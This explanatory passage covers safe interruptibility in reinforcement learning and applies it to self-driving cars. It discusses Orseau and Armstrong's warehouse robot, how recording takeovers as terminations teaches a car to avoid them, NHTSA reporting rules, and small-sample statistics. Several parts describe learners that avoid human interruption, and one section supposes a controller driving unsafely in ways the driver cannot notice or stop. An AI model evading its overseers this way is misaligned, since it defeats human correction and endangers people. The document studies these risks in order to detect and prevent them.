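Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, look for learners that neither avoid nor seek interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. These shutdowns reduce the average reward for the outdoor job to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator still prefers it to carry boxes.

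Whether a learner picks up this bias depends on how it calculates its targets. The Q-learning algorithm adds the discounted value of the best next action to the reward just received, while the Sarsa algorithm uses the value of the next action actually taken. If the operator forces the robot to stop, only Sarsa's target includes the forced stop. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still converges to the policy that would be best without interruptions, while Sarsa may not. Sarsa also becomes indifferent to interruptions if its target uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

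The proof for these two algorithms assumes a finite number of states and enough exploration. The operator therefore can't interrupt every time from the start, though the probability of interruption may rise towards 1 as learning continues. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, can easily be made indifferent to interruption.

For driving, two other conditions matter more. First, the interruption must force an action, and the learner must still count the reward that comes afterward. Kendall and colleagues used an algorithm related to Q-learning, but they recorded each takeover as a termination, which removes future reward from the learning target, so their controller learned to avoid takeovers.

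Second, the reward must already describe good driving. Kendall and colleagues rewarded only forward speed, so their controller learned to stay in its lane only because episodes ended when a person took over. If it had been indifferent to takeovers, it would have had no reason to steer.

### One takeover recorded in two ways

Suppose our car receives a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, so steady driving has a value of 100. If the safety driver takes over once, the learning target for the car's last action depends on how the code records the takeover and on what was happening at the time.

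| Situation | Recorded as a termination | Recorded as a truncation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car was about to leave the road | Target of 1: it learns to avoid drifting outwards | Target of perhaps 80: it learns little about the danger |
| The car was safe and the driver was nervous | Target of 1: it learns to avoid what worried the driver | Target of 100: the takeover has no effect |

The 80 illustrates how far bootstrapping might overestimate the value of a position from which no episode continues. The code can make the learner indifferent to the takeover, but this also removes the warning about the road edge.

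Treating every takeover as a termination can teach the car to avoid harmless places. Suppose the driver takes over on one in ten crossings of a narrow bridge that the car would always cross safely on its own. Ending the episode at each takeover lowers the value of approaching the bridge from 100 to about 90. A controller that can choose its route would then prefer a detour worth 95, for the same reason that the robot stays indoors.

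The safest approach is to record why the driver took over, and to use termination for danger and truncation for everything else. The driver can enter the reason by pressing a button after the car has stopped. If the reason is unclear, the recording of the drive can at least show how close the car came to the lane edge or to another vehicle.

### Avoiding the danger or the driver's reaction

A controller can reduce takeovers by driving more safely, or by driving unsafely in ways the driver doesn't notice or can't stop in time. If takeovers and crashes both end the episode without a penalty, unsafe driving can yield more reward. Suppose a takeover now would prevent a crash two seconds later. Without the takeover, the car collects 20 more steps of reward, worth about 18. The takeover is the better outcome for the learner only if the crash carries a penalty of more than about 22 on top of the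 lost future reward.

Kendall and colleagues report no sign of such behaviour, but their car was slow and its driver attentive, so it had little opportunity to learn it. The risk is greater for a controller that trains for months with the same few drivers. Those drivers may also come to trust the car and wait longer before intervening, which would lower the number of takeovers even if the car's driving had not changed.

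Researchers can separate these explanations by measuring danger independently of the driver, for instance by the shortest time to collision on each trip. If takeovers become rarer but close calls don't, either the controller has adapted to the driver or the driver has become more tolerant. Testing the same controller with a driver who has never ridden in the car would help distinguish the two.

A takeover just before a crash can also hide the controller's failure if the statistics attribute the crash to the person. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, prevents this in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) by counting the automation as involved if it was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company must therefore report a crash that meets the other criteria, such as a death or an airbag deployment, even if the automation disengaged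 five seconds before impact. In its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the 30 seconds to allow for the time a handover takes and for confusion about who is driving. It declined to require reports of near misses, so these statistics omit takeovers that prevent a crash.

### What a few takeovers can establish

Kendall and colleagues' best controller drove 250 m without a takeover. By the 3/D rule for failure-free driving, its true rate could still be as high as 12 takeovers per kilometre, or one every 83 m. Driving straight ahead needed 44 per kilometre, so the controller had clearly learned to steer. We can't tell from this test whether it would have lasted another 100 m or another 10 km. The published figures are also for each model's best performance. The difference between one takeover with raw images and none with compressed images could easily be chance.

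Tennenholtz and colleagues' 512 endings are a much larger sample of decisions, but they come from only five people. If one passenger in five dislikes a manoeuvre, about a third of random groups of five would include no such passenger. More recordings from the same five supervisors would improve the model's predictions of their decisions, but would add no data on preferences that none of them share.

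Kendall and colleagues point out that takeovers also become less useful as a training signal when the driving improves. A controller that needs one takeover every 8 m gets plenty of feedback in an afternoon. If takeovers happen only once every 1,000 km, a car travelling at 100 km/h has to drive for ten hours to produce a single example, and the driver has to stay alert throughout.
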